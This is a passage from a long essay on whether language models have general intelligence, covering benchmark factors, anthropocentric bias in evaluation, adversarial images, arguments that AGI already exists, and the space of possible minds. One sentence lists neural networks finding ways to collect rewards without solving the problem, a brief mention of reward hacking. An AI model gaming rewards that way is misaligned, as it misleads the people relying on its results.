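Language models could have a general dimension if companies spend more on every ability with each new model, even if improving one ability doesn't improve the others. Similarly, rich countries tend to have better hospitals and better railways than poor ones because they have more money to spend on both, although building a railway doesn't improve medical care.

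Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls this possibility the "contingent" world. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

When Epoch analysed the data behind its index, the main dimension captured about half of the variation, and a smaller second dimension also appeared. Models that scored high on the second were good at operating software on their own but worse at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and that work apparently did not make Claude exceptional at mathematics. Epoch takes this as evidence for the contingent world, though only slight evidence, since the second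 dimension was barely distinguishable from noise.

Model size is another possible common cause. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, tended to score higher on the general factor, but parameter counts explained only about a quarter of the variation in it. Computing power depends on how long a model is trained as well as its size, so it could explain more. Even a perfect correlation with computing power would not show whether models have a single general ability, because extra computing power might strengthen one shared ability or many separate ones.

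Epoch suggests testing models on something unusual that no developer has trained for. If scores on it followed the general dimension, that would favour the deep world. But companies don't publish everything they train on, so outsiders can't be sure what is unusual for a model.

An experiment would be more convincing than another correlation. A company could train identical copies of a model further, each in a different subject but with the same amount of computing power, and then test every copy in every subject. If extra training in mathematics also made a model better at law and at planning a journey, the subjects would share at least some underlying ability. If each copy improved only in its own subject, the general dimension would mostly reflect what companies had chosen to pay for. The result could well fall in between, with training in mathematics improving physics a great deal and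 journey planning hardly at all.

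## Anthropocentric bias in judging whether machines are intelligent

Epoch's index ranks language models against each other, but people who ask whether the models are intelligent usually compare them with humans. Critics often call these comparisons anthropocentric, meaning they treat human traits or performance as the standard for something that need not be human. The complaint can be about a definition, a test or a judgement of methods.

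Suppose a lost dog finds its way home from ten miles away by smell. An anthropocentric definition of navigation might require reading a map, which dogs can't do. An anthropocentric test might use photographs of road junctions, which don't smell of the places they show. And someone who watched the dog arrive might still make an anthropocentric judgement of its method, insisting that it hadn't really navigated because a person would have used landmarks.

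Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to human-centred definitions of AGI. They ask why apes aren't the standard, since apes presumably have general intelligence too, even though they do badly at human tasks such as spelling. One answer is that people have a special interest in human work, so defining AGI by human tasks is a choice of subject rather than a bias. It becomes a mistake only when someone treats the result as a verdict on intelligence in general. Tests of intelligence and judgements about a machine's methods are different, because they can give the wrong answer even when everyone agrees on the definition.

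### Competence and performance

An exam result doesn't always show what a student knows, because a student can pass by cheating or fail by panicking. For this reason, linguists and psychologists, following Noam Chomsky, distinguish competence from performance. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, adapt the distinction to machines. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

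Psychologists who test people worry that someone may score well without having the ability being tested, and also that someone who has the ability may score badly. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers who test language models worry almost entirely about the first problem, suspecting that a good score comes from a trick but accepting a bad score as evidence that the model lacks the ability. Millière and Rathkopf call this auxiliary oversight because it overlooks auxiliary factors, meaning obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested.

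A test can hide a model's ability by requiring it to do an extra task. Hu and Frank tested whether models were sensitive to grammar in two ways. They asked a model which was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and they checked which sentence the model gave a higher probability. Models often did better when judged by probability. A model can apparently follow a rule of grammar without being able to answer questions about it, just as most English speakers put adjectives in the right order without being able to explain the rules.

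Unequal instructions can also distort a comparison. Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat models at making a verb agree with a distant noun, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Lampinen put a few examples in the models' input, the models did as well as people or better, even on harder sentences than the people had seen.

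Sometimes a model only needs more computation to reach the right answer. One experimental model was given a puzzle in which someone making lamps out of glow sticks and jars has to buy larger jars because something is too big. After a few steps of internal processing, the model favoured the jars as the thing that was too big. After more steps it favoured the glow sticks, which is correct. Other models have learned a general method for clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2, but for a while the answers they had memorized interfered with it.

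This kind of defence is easy to abuse, because anyone can invent an obstacle to excuse a failure. For example, researchers have tested models on puzzles such as "If abc becomes abd, what does ijk become?" Webb and colleagues found that models matched or beat the average person, but Lewis and Mitchell found that models did worse when the puzzle used a scrambled alphabet. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, and that the models counted badly unless they could run code. Running code might remove an irrelevant obstacle or supply a missing part of the ability, depending on whether counting is part of drawing an analogy. Lampinen's result is more convincing, because a few examples only showed the models what the task was.

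The phrase "under ideal conditions" also needs limits. Otherwise, anyone who could follow a chess engine's code by hand would count as competent at grandmaster chess. A claim about competence should specify the time and tools it assumes.

A lack of information can also be mistaken for a lack of ability. In Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, the legal philosopher Brian Leiter says that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. He attributes this to judges sometimes having political or economic reasons that they leave out of their written opinions, so a model trained on the opinions doesn't learn those reasons. A reader replied that this would make the models ignorant, not unintelligent. That seems right, because a brilliant student who had read only the opinions would make the same mistakes.

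Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for discounting a machine's success because its method differs from the human one. Suppose a model learns a procedure that can add any two numbers but that people don't use. They would call the model competent. They wouldn't call a giant table of memorized sums competent, because it couldn't answer a sum that wasn't in it. Researchers can tell the two apart by trying new sums or by examining the model's internal calculations.

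Humans are the only undisputed example of thinking in language, and language models learned from human writing, so it makes sense for research to start from human abilities. Millière and Rathkopf agree, but they treat those abilities as a guide to what to look for, not as conditions that a machine must meet. If the definition of memory required neurons, for example, no experiment could ever find memory in a computer, and the question would no longer be empirical.

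### Imaginary humans and small mirrors

Comparisons can also be unfair because they exaggerate what humans can do. Four common criticisms of neural networks are that they need too much data, break easily, are impossible to understand, and find ways to collect rewards without really solving the problem. The philosopher Buckner argues in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* that these criticisms rest on biased comparisons with people. He uses "anthropofabulation" to mean defining a mental ability in human terms while also exaggerating how good humans are at it.

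For instance, people complain that a neural network can't explain its decisions, though they can't reliably explain their own. In an experiment reported by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the best. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that position could have mattered. A machine could therefore lack insight into its own decisions and still be as intelligent as a person, although this doesn't make neural networks any easier to understand.

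Animals have faced unfair tests for much longer than machines have. The primatologist Frans de Waal argued that researchers often underestimated animals because the tests suited humans. In the mirror test, for example, a researcher marks an animal where it can see the mark only in a mirror, then watches whether it touches the mark. Elephants had failed this test when the mirrors were much smaller than their bodies. In 2006, Joshua Plotnik, de Waal and Diana Reiss gave three elephants at the Bronx Zoo a mirror about eight feet square. One, Happy, repeatedly used her trunk to touch the white cross marked on her forehead.

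The other two elephants did not touch their marks. They may not have recognized themselves, or they may not have cared about a mark, since elephants regularly cover themselves in mud. A failure can have many causes, so one clear success is better evidence of what elephants can do than several failures.

### Images that fool machines

The psychologist Chaz Firestone has applied similar lessons to machines, using adversarial images, which are pictures designed to make a machine answer wrongly. In a well-known example from 2014, Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues at Google added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda. The photograph looked the same to people, but an image classifier, a program that labels pictures, called it a gibbon with 99% confidence. Goodfellow's team concluded that such classifiers don't learn the concepts behind their labels, and compared the classifiers to a "Potemkin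 village", a false front that looks real only from certain angles. Gary Marcus later pointed to a classifier that labelled yellow and black stripes as a school bus, and argued that such systems lack any deep understanding of what they label.

A person would call the stripes "stripes", but a classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels that may not include that word, so "school bus" is not such a strange answer. Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou gave people the same restriction by showing them adversarial images and asking them to guess which label a machine had chosen. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), also by Buckner, reports that people guessed correctly well above chance for most of the images.

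This doesn't explain the panda, because people can't see what changed. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) found a possible explanation through an experiment in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They imperceptibly altered a photograph of, say, a dog until a classifier classed it as a cat, then labeled the photograph "cat". They did this with a collection of photographs, choosing the new labels at random, so most of the labels looked wrong to a person. Then they trained a new classifier on this collection alone and tested it on ordinary photographs.

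The new classifier got about 63% of the ordinary photographs right, compared with 10% for random guessing among the ten categories. It couldn't have learned to recognize cats from what a person could see, because the visible animals had nothing to do with the labels. It must have learned from the imperceptible patterns, so those patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs of cats. In another version, the classifier still got about 44% right, even though each kind of object always got the same wrong label in training, so that what was visible pointed to the wrong answer.

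Ilyas and colleagues call such patterns non-robust features because they predict the label well but can be altered by a tiny change to the picture. When the team removed these features from the training pictures, classifiers became harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photographs. Bees similarly find nectar using ultraviolet markings that people can't see. If someone painted those markings on a leaf, a bee might land on it, but that wouldn't show that bees know nothing about flowers.

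Researchers still disagree about how closely these features relate to the objects in the pictures. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small parts of things people recognize, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that the features were much less useful to networks trained without labels, which suggests that they are shortcuts peculiar to one way of training. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial images exploit blind spots in a particular network rather than predictive features. Goodfellow and Marcus could therefore be right about some errors but not others.

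A bizarre error is therefore weak evidence that a system understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel similarly conclude that if machines have unfamiliar strengths and weaknesses, even very capable ones will sometimes fail at tasks that seem easy. But such errors can be a good reason not to use a machine. A self-driving car that misreads a slightly altered stop sign is dangerous even if it has detected a real pattern, because road signs are designed for people to read.

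### The argument that AGI already exists

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and two other professors at the University of California San Diego argue that AGI has already arrived. They use a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do. They assume that individual people have it, setting aside LeCun's view that not even humans are general. No person is perfect or can do everything, so they say nobody should demand that of a machine. They also argue that people should recognize intelligence in machines the way they recognize it in each other, from behaviour alone.

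They sort the behavioural evidence into three tiers. Erika Johnson, who described their argument for the university, lists what each requires:

- The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a test reported in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.
- The expert tier requires gold medals in academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
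- The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and colleagues argued that the best language models had reached the first two tiers, and that the third was unnecessary because hardly any humans reach it. The solution of the Navier–Stokes problem later that year is a strong candidate for the third tier.

Much of their article answers objections, including the objection that intelligence requires a body. They reply that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not diminish his intelligence. They say people demand a body only of AI, and they call this an anthropocentric bias. Will Conner, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, thinks this misses the point. He argues that a body matters because general intelligence requires adapting to feedback from the world,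 which Hawking could do. Conner is right that this objection is more serious, but a body isn't the only source of feedback. A program also gets feedback when it writes code, runs it and reads the error messages.

Language models also don't set their own goals. Chen and colleagues compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. A commenter on Leiter Reports objects that nobody has specified the task in a truly new situation, so a general intelligence must be able to decide what is worth doing. Another commenter replies that companies avoid giving models their own goals because they want predictable products, and that researchers have built agents that do invent goals. Those agents show that machines can have some autonomy, but they don't show whether intelligence requires it. A consultant who works only on clients' problems may be as intelligent as one who chooses their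 own, so Chen and colleagues seem right that a system can be intelligent without setting its own goals. But a system that waited for every instruction would not meet OpenAI's definition of AGI, which requires "highly autonomous systems".

Chen and colleagues give a weaker reply to the objection that children learn a language from far fewer words than a model needs. They say that someone who took ten years to become a chess master plays as well as someone who took one year. That is true of chess, but if both had a month to learn an unfamiliar game, most people would bet on the one who had learned chess in a year. The reply therefore works for definitions of AGI based on what a system can already do, but not for those based on what it can learn.

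Daniel Story, also writing on Daily Nous, notes that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by the tasks humans can do, some of which involve moving about and handling things, yet call it anthropocentric to require such tasks. They could answer that controlling a body isn't a cognitive task, but then they would need to explain what "cognitive" means. Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, points out that if cognitive tasks are just the ones that require intelligence, the definition is circular.

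A better answer is to use human abilities as a standard for how broad an intelligence must be, without requiring it to have those same abilities. Chen and colleagues come close to this in saying that clear cases set the standard for "sufficient" breadth. On this reading, the radio alien could qualify by having an equally wide range of different abilities. But Chen and colleagues would then have to give up their opening definition, and someone would have to decide how to compare the breadth of two different sets of abilities.

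### The look-up table

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to judging intelligence by behaviour alone. In principle, someone could write a table of every possible typed conversation up to a certain length, with a sensible reply to each. A machine that looked up the replies would converse as well as a person, but Maudlin says that nobody would call it intelligent, and that the only intelligence involved would be that of the people who wrote the table. Ned Block made a similar argument famous in 1981.

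No such table could exist, because 30 characters can form about 10^1477 different messages of 1,000 characters, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Maudlin replies that the example is about what is possible in principle. This is a good reply to anyone who equates intelligent behaviour with intelligence, as Legg and Hutter do when they count a huge table of precomputed answers as intelligent. But Chen and colleagues need only the weaker claim that behaviour is good evidence of intelligence. That claim allows for exceptions, just as smoke is good evidence of fire even though a theatre can make smoke without one.

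A table that stored a reply to every possible message would be too large to exist, so a real machine that answers new questions well must be working out at least some of the answers. Maudlin says language models prove that an unintelligent system can give generally good answers without being larger than the universe. But this assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is what he is trying to show.

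Maudlin's other argument is stronger. When a person answers a question well, it matters that the answer came from a normal human brain and not from a phone hidden under the desk. He compares this to judging whether something in a grocery store was grown, where a quick look is usually enough unless many people have been making imitation fruit. He therefore denies that asking for more evidence from a computer than from a person is a bias. He would trust the behaviour of a silicon-based alien more than a computer's, because the alien would presumably have evolved, so he isn't just favouring human biology.

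A reader asked Maudlin whether any performance could be good enough to convince him. He answered that output alone never could. His answer leaves room for evidence about how a system produces its output, a process he wants to be "appropriately similar" to the human one. If he means that a machine must follow the same steps as a person, his requirement is what Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism. If he means that the machine must use a general method instead of a lookup table, they would agree with him, and researchers could look for that method inside the machine.

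### Machines built to imitate

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, argues that language models' behaviour can be explained without crediting them with intelligence, because engineers built them to predict text and their operating principles are known. The mechanisms of the human mind, by contrast, are not fully understood, and the concept of intelligence came from humans. Vannacci would accept that a machine had AGI only if its known mechanism could not fully explain its behaviour.

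No machine that people fully understand could meet this standard, however capable it is. If neuroscientists one day explained every movement of a person's hand in terms of brain cells, Vannacci's reasoning would also suggest that the person had never needed intelligence to write a letter. But a complete explanation in terms of cells doesn't have to rule out an explanation in terms of thoughts. People can also know that a model learned by predicting text without knowing how it answers a question. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* article, says of such systems that "we do not understand why we were successful".

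Another worry is that companies design language models to produce the signs that people use to recognize intelligence. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, calls it circular to build a system and evaluate it with the same tests. This is a problem when the test is only an indirect sign of the ability being judged. A company that trained a model on old bar exams, for example, could raise the model's score without making it better at legal work. It isn't a problem when engineers design a bridge to carry lorries and then test it by driving lorries over it, because the test is the job the bridge was built to do. Testers can reduce the problem by using new, private questions or by watching the system do the actual work.

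Salvaggio prefers to say that a model behaves "as if" it knows the law, but admits that the distinction between knowing and behaving as if one knows hardly matters for coding, because a program either works or it doesn't. The difference is clearer for someone who wants comfort from a companion who is really present, or testimony from someone who has felt a police baton. A machine might lack that presence and experience and still be very good at solving problems.

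Feser makes a more general version of the objection. Stage magicians can improve their tricks forever without performing real magic, and Feser thinks that computers likewise only simulate intelligence, because they process symbols without grasping their meaning. But some simulations are the real thing. Simulated addition, unlike a simulated storm, does what the original does, because it gives the right sum. For Feser, intelligence consists of forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another. The reasoning seems to be like addition, since a computer that checks a proof has really checked it. Whether the computer grasps the concepts is harder to settle, and Feser is right that behaviour alone can't settle it.

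### When likeness to humans is evidence

Chen and colleagues want to judge people and machines by the same standard, but the same standard can require different evidence. Someone who passes the bar exam can almost certainly also follow a conversation and notice that a client is frightened, even though the exam tests neither ability. A machine's score on the same exam gives much less reason to expect these abilities. An employer who wanted both could reasonably accept the exam result from a person and give the machine a further test. The employer would be using human likeness as evidence, as Maudlin recommends, without being biased.

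The employer would have less reason for caution as the machine did more of the work. After it had spent a year interviewing hundreds of clients well, the fact that it wasn't human would be weak evidence that it couldn't interview the next one. Anyone who still denied its ability only because it worked differently from a person would be biased. So would someone who tested it without giving it the client's file and then blamed it for not knowing the facts.

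A machine's likeness to humans can also lead people to overestimate its intelligence. When a person writes a fluent, well-organized letter about a legal problem, the reader can usually assume that the writer understands the problem. Readers who assume the same of a chatbot are relying on a connection between good writing and understanding that they have observed only in humans.

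## The space of possible minds and the place of human minds in it

Fluent writing and understanding go together in humans, but humans are only one kind of mind. In *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* (1984), the British philosopher Aaron Sloman proposed that researchers chart the other kinds too. According to the summary in Yampolskiy's *The Universe of Minds* (2014), each point in the space is a "behaving system", and researchers should survey what different minds can do, then explain those abilities by how the minds are built. Sloman suggested describing the designs as virtual machines, which are made of software and can work the same way on different hardware.

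Sloman thought that the space of possible minds has many discontinuities, with no single boundary between things that have minds and things that don't. A computer program, for example, either has an instruction to repeat a step until something changes or lacks one. A small change in design can therefore add a new ability all at once. Sloman concluded that researchers should ask how systems resemble each other and how they differ, rather than which ones have minds.

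In the 1990s he added a second space, of niches, which are sets of requirements a design might have to meet. A design that suits one niche may fail in another, so comparing two designs usually produces a list of trade-offs rather than showing that one is better overall.

### Counting possible minds

In 2008, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky drew a map of mind designs with regions but no labelled dimensions. In a version that Yampolskiy quotes, all humans fit in a "tiny little circle" inside a slightly larger one for all biological life, and the rest of the map is for minds in general. The whole map lies within a still larger space of optimization processes, which includes natural selection because evolution produces complicated machinery without having a mind.

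Yudkowsky concluded that people shouldn't generalize about what all AIs will do. There are about 2^1,000,000,000,000 possible designs that take up a trillion bits or less, so a claim about all of them has that many chances to be false. The warning is sensible, because people tend to imagine what they would do in the machine's place. But the number of possible designs is weak evidence against a generalization. The claim that every even number is divisible by two covers infinitely many cases and is still true. Some generalizations about minds are equally safe, such as that no computer program can learn to predict every computable string of digits.

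The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that there are infinitely many possible minds. He reasons that an accurate simulation of a brain would be a program, that every program is a string of 0s and 1s, and that every such string is a whole number. He therefore defines a mind as any whole number whose program would behave intelligently if it had a real or virtual body. To prove that there are infinitely many minds, he imagines one whose favourite number is N, then copies of it whose favourite numbers are N + 1, N + 2 and so on. Each copy counts as a new mind because it has different information. He gets the same result by adding a delay of one nanosecond after each step of a program, then two, then three. Since only about 100 billion humans have ever lived, he concludes that human minds are a tiny part of the space and that the differences between them are trivial.

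The proof works if one accepts his way of telling minds apart, but the minds it counts are near-duplicates, so it doesn't show that possible minds are very diverse. One could likewise write infinitely many pancake recipes that differ only in how many pancakes they make.

Any finite collection of minds is a negligible share of an infinite space of possible minds. This applies to all the minds that will ever exist, so it doesn't make human minds unusual. It also doesn't mean that a mind chosen at random would almost certainly be unlike ours. Infinitely many minds, like Legg and Hutter's infinitely many environments, can't all have the same weight, so the odds depend on which minds someone decides to give more.

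### Tasks no human could learn

Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, calls an agent general if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. Humans fail this test because they can't learn some things that computers have learned, such as working out passwords from the sound of typing or telling from a picture of someone's retina whether the person smokes.

His most interesting example comes from LeCun. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. If a surgeon scrambled their order in infancy, LeCun says, the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the brain's wiring relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the picture. A simple neural network in which every input connects to every unit does not rely on the order of its inputs, so it would learn equally well if they were scrambled.

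Yampolskiy concludes that humans are not the end point of the space of possible minds, that human-level AI would not be AGI, and that AGI would be the same thing as superintelligence. The first conclusion is surely right. The other two depend on a definition of AGI that no machine could meet, since every program that predicts the digits of strings fails on some string that another program predicts correctly. So *Human ≠ AGI* shows that humans lack absolute generality, but a superintelligent computer would lack it too.

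### Human-likeness and consciousness

Murray Shanahan, a cognitive roboticist who took up Sloman's phrase, asks how consciousness is spread through the space of possible minds. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (Shanahan, 2024) describes a graph on which each point is a creature or machine. One axis is human-likeness, and the other is capacity for consciousness, meaning how far words such as "awareness", "feeling" and "emotion" apply. He concludes that nothing can be very unlike a human and still have some capacity for consciousness, and he calls the resulting empty region of the graph the "void of inscrutability".

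Shanahan follows the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein in holding that words for consciousness get their meaning from behaviour and other things that people can observe together. To find out whether these words apply to an unfamiliar being, people must be able to meet it in a shared world and see what it is trying to do. They can do this with an octopus by diving and spending time with it. If astronauts found a featureless white cube on the Moon, scientists might discover that it was running a simulated world with an agent inside, and engineers might then find a way to enter that world and interact with the agent. But if some complex thing's behaviour stayed unintelligible whatever anyone tried, the words would have no use, and Shanahan thinks there would be no hidden fact about whether it was conscious.

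The void therefore follows from Shanahan's view of language, not from evidence about strange beings. Someone who thinks there is a fact about what it is like to be a bat, whether or not anyone can describe it, has no reason to accept that the region is empty. Shanahan himself calls it foolish to draw the graph.

On his account, an octopus is only mildly exotic. A 2021 report assessed the evidence for sentience, the capacity for feelings such as pain, using eight criteria based on behaviour and the nervous system. It concluded with high confidence that octopuses met seven of them. The UK legally recognized octopuses as sentient in 2022.

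A language model is harder to place. Its conversation is very human-like, but Shanahan calls its underlying workings "radically exotic". At any point, a chatbot is playing a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, and a user can go back to an earlier point and get a different character. Shanahan argued that a chatbot that only exchanges text isn't a candidate for consciousness, because nobody can share a world with it, but that a robot controlled by a language model could be one. His later *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* looks for an idea of consciousness that might suit such disembodied systems. Closer To Truth's *Shanahan's Embodied Insights from Disembodied Minds* quotes him as placing them "at the very edge of the void of inscrutability".

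### Is the human level an arbitrary point?

The human level is not necessarily an arbitrary marker just because humans occupy a tiny part of a vast space of possible minds. We can't infer from the number of possible minds which ones people will build. Almost every possible arrangement of ten thousand bricks is a heap, yet builders mostly make walls. Forecasters need to know about the much smaller set of AIs that people could discover in the near future, which a commenter asked about on MinibearRex's (2012) *The Design Space of Minds in General*, a discussion of Yudkowsky's map.

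The kinds of AI that get built depend on what their builders select for. In *The space of minds*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compares the pressures that shape animals and language models. Evolution shaped animals to survive and reproduce in a dangerous world, often in groups. Companies first train language models to imitate human text, then to solve set tasks, and increasingly to please users. An animal that fails at one vital task may die, so evolution favours all-round competence. Companies keep using models that can't count the letters in a word, and Karpathy thinks this tolerance is partly why the models' abilities are so uneven. These observations are informal, but unlike a count of possible programs, they bear on what future AI will be like.

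Calling human minds a "speck" also implies distances between minds, which depend on the features being compared. Yudkowsky remarked that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia. People and petunias share much of their molecular machinery but behave very differently. Similarly, an octopus is closer to a person than a language model is in biology, but further away in its use of language.

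| | Person | Octopus | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descends from living ancestors | yes | yes | no |
| Has nerve cells | yes | yes | no |
| Moves a body to find food | yes | yes | no |
| Holds a conversation | yes | no | yes |
| Does arithmetic | yes | no | yes |
| Tells stories | yes | no | yes |

If distance is the number of differences, the octopus and the language model are equally far from the person, with three differences each. Counting the traits differently changes this: the language model is farther away if having a body counts twice, and the octopus is farther away if conversation is split into listening and replying. An axis for human-likeness based on the original count would put the two at the same point, even though they differ from each other on every row.

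Chilson and Schwitzgebel acknowledge this dependence on a point of view. They call an intelligence "familiar" to the extent that it thinks like us and "strange" to the extent that it doesn't, and they say that people should specify who "us" is. Outward familiarity means acting like us on tasks that require intelligence, and inward familiarity means doing so by the same mechanisms. They consider dogs more familiar than octopuses, and AI the strangest intelligence yet. That seems right about a language model's internal mechanisms. But a chatbot is outwardly more familiar than an octopus by their definition, at least to someone who wants help with a task such as preparing a tax return.

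Even if everyone agreed on how to measure the distance between minds, a tiny region of the space could still matter. People can live in only a minute part of the universe's range of temperatures, but anyone designing a heating system has good reason to aim for it. The human level might even be a natural boundary if one of Sloman's discontinuities lies nearby. Language is a possible example, since a species that can explain its discoveries doesn't have to make them again in every generation. This is speculation, because nobody has shown that machines change abruptly at the human level. Goertzel may still be right that the human level is arbitrary, but the size of the space isn't evidence for it.

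### Reasons to expect minds like ours

Language models learn mostly from human writing, so human categories are among the most prominent patterns available to them. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) look for concepts that models have and humans lack, but for this reason they still expect models' concepts to overlap substantially with human ones.

Minds that face the same problems may also find similar solutions. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived five or six hundred million years ago and had nothing like a complex brain, according to a Preposterous Universe podcast episode. Both lines later developed elaborate nervous systems. TED's *Want to know what aliens will be like?* reports that the common octopus has about half a billion neurons, roughly six times as many as a mouse. Its eye, like ours, forms an image with a lens. People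 and octopuses both have to move around, find food and mate, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel note, but a language model has none of these needs.

But it does learn from data about the same universe. Yampolskiy quotes an argument by the physicist Max Tegmark and colleagues that natural data has unusually simple structure, partly because things mostly affect what is near them. Neural networks are well suited to such structure. If brains are too, both might succeed and fail on many of the same problems. Convergent evolution is well established in animals, but extending the idea to machines is conjecture.

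The most specific proposal is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues put forward in 2024. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation. The hypothesis is that as networks grow, their representations become more alike, even when one network learned from pictures and another from text, because both are approaching the same statistical model of reality. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence of convergence, including convergence with the human brain, "already overwhelming", but says that researchers don't agree on what the networks are converging towards.

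Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some of this convergence came from how researchers had measured it. Local measures check how many of each item's nearest neighbours are the same in both networks. With 1,001 items and ten neighbours each, two unrelated networks should share about 1% of neighbours by chance, however large the networks are. Global measures compare the whole pattern of similarities among the items. On these, unrelated networks score higher by chance when they use longer lists of numbers to represent each item, so bigger networks look more alike.

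Depth causes a similar problem. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks give 144 comparisons and two 48-layer networks give 2,304, so the deeper pair has many more chances to match by luck.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items, so that a picture of a dog might be paired with a caption about a boat. They recalculated the score many times and counted only the agreement that exceeded what shuffling produced. The global convergence largely disappeared. Networks still agreed on which items were neighbours, even between vision and language models, but not on the distances to those neighbours. Two networks might both put a cat near a tiger without agreeing on how near. The team therefore proposed an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge only on which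 things are near each other.

Later work disputes where the line falls. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) compared 204 pairs of models and found that larger vision models generally agreed more, both locally and globally, under a loose standard of agreement. Both kinds of agreement weakened as the standard became stricter. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) rank the standards and point out that the Platonic hypothesis claims agreement at the top of the ranking, while the evidence for it is shared neighbours, a standard near the bottom.

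As with the octopus, "alike" means nothing until someone chooses a measure. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can say whether the Platonic hypothesis is true until they choose one. Almost any two networks agree if the standard is permissive enough and there are few enough items, but networks of different designs generally can't agree if every distance has to match.

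*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that the reported alignment may partly reflect spurious correlations. The networks shared more neighbours than they did when the items were shuffled, so chance alone can't explain the overlap, but they could have learned the same quirks from similar data.

Networks can also agree for reasons other than learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained language models with random settings scored 0.864 on a global measure of similarity, while trained models scored 0.612. The trained models agreed mostly in the early stages of processing a problem, and most strongly on hard problems that they got wrong. The paper concludes that their similarity comes from their architecture and the statistics of language, not from a common model of reality.

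That conclusion goes further than the comparison supports. The lower score shows that training makes models less alike overall, but the agreement that remains could still reflect the world. Two diaries are less alike than two blank notebooks, yet if both mention a storm on the same day, there probably was one.

Experiments so far show that different networks partly agree on which things are similar. The Platonic and Aristotelian hypotheses are conjectures about how this agreement will develop. Neither, if true, would show that machines will think like people, because two networks could agree on a distinction that no human makes.

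### Reasons to expect strange minds

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain strange because its architecture, environment and goals differ so much from ours. They compare it to wings that evolved independently, which all keep animals in the air but have different designs and work better in different conditions. Similarly, a machine could match people on most tasks and still fail where people don't. The uneven abilities of current models support this, but it is a conjecture that the pattern will last, and it could prove wrong if companies find and repair the weaknesses one by one.

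Pierucci and colleagues ask whether a language model might be stranger still, using distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept. They call these distinctions xeno-representations. In their notation, M is the set of all distinctions that a model represents and uses, and H is the set that people can interpret. The xeno-representations are those in M but not in H.

They support the idea with a mathematical argument. A property of a network's internal states is any way of dividing those states into two groups. If there are infinitely many possible states, the properties can't all be numbered in a list, even an endless one. All finite descriptions can be numbered in such a list, so some properties have no finite description in any human language, including mathematics.

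A real network has only finitely many states, because computers store numbers to limited precision. Any property could therefore be described by listing the states it covers, but there are far too many properties to describe them all this way. Ten units that are each either on or off have 1,024 possible states and about 10^308 possible properties.

The mathematics is correct, but nearly all of these properties are arbitrary groupings that no network uses. Like Yampolskiy's count, the argument shows how much is possible but not what exists. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it to experiments to determine whether trained models contain any xeno-representations.

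They argue that researchers keep finding familiar concepts inside models, such as truth, refusal and sentiment, because most methods begin with a human concept and search for it. Such methods are bound to miss anything else. This criticism is fair, but it would apply equally if there were nothing else to find. They propose looking for an internal pattern that turns up reliably and changes the model's behaviour when researchers alter it, but for which every attempt at a stable interpretation fails.

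The last condition is the hardest to judge, because people can learn new concepts. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, but English speakers can see the difference and quickly learn the words. Researchers may later find a good name for a pattern they can't name now. The non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs are perhaps the closest thing to an example, although some may turn out to be small pieces of ordinary things.

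### Intelligence and moral standing

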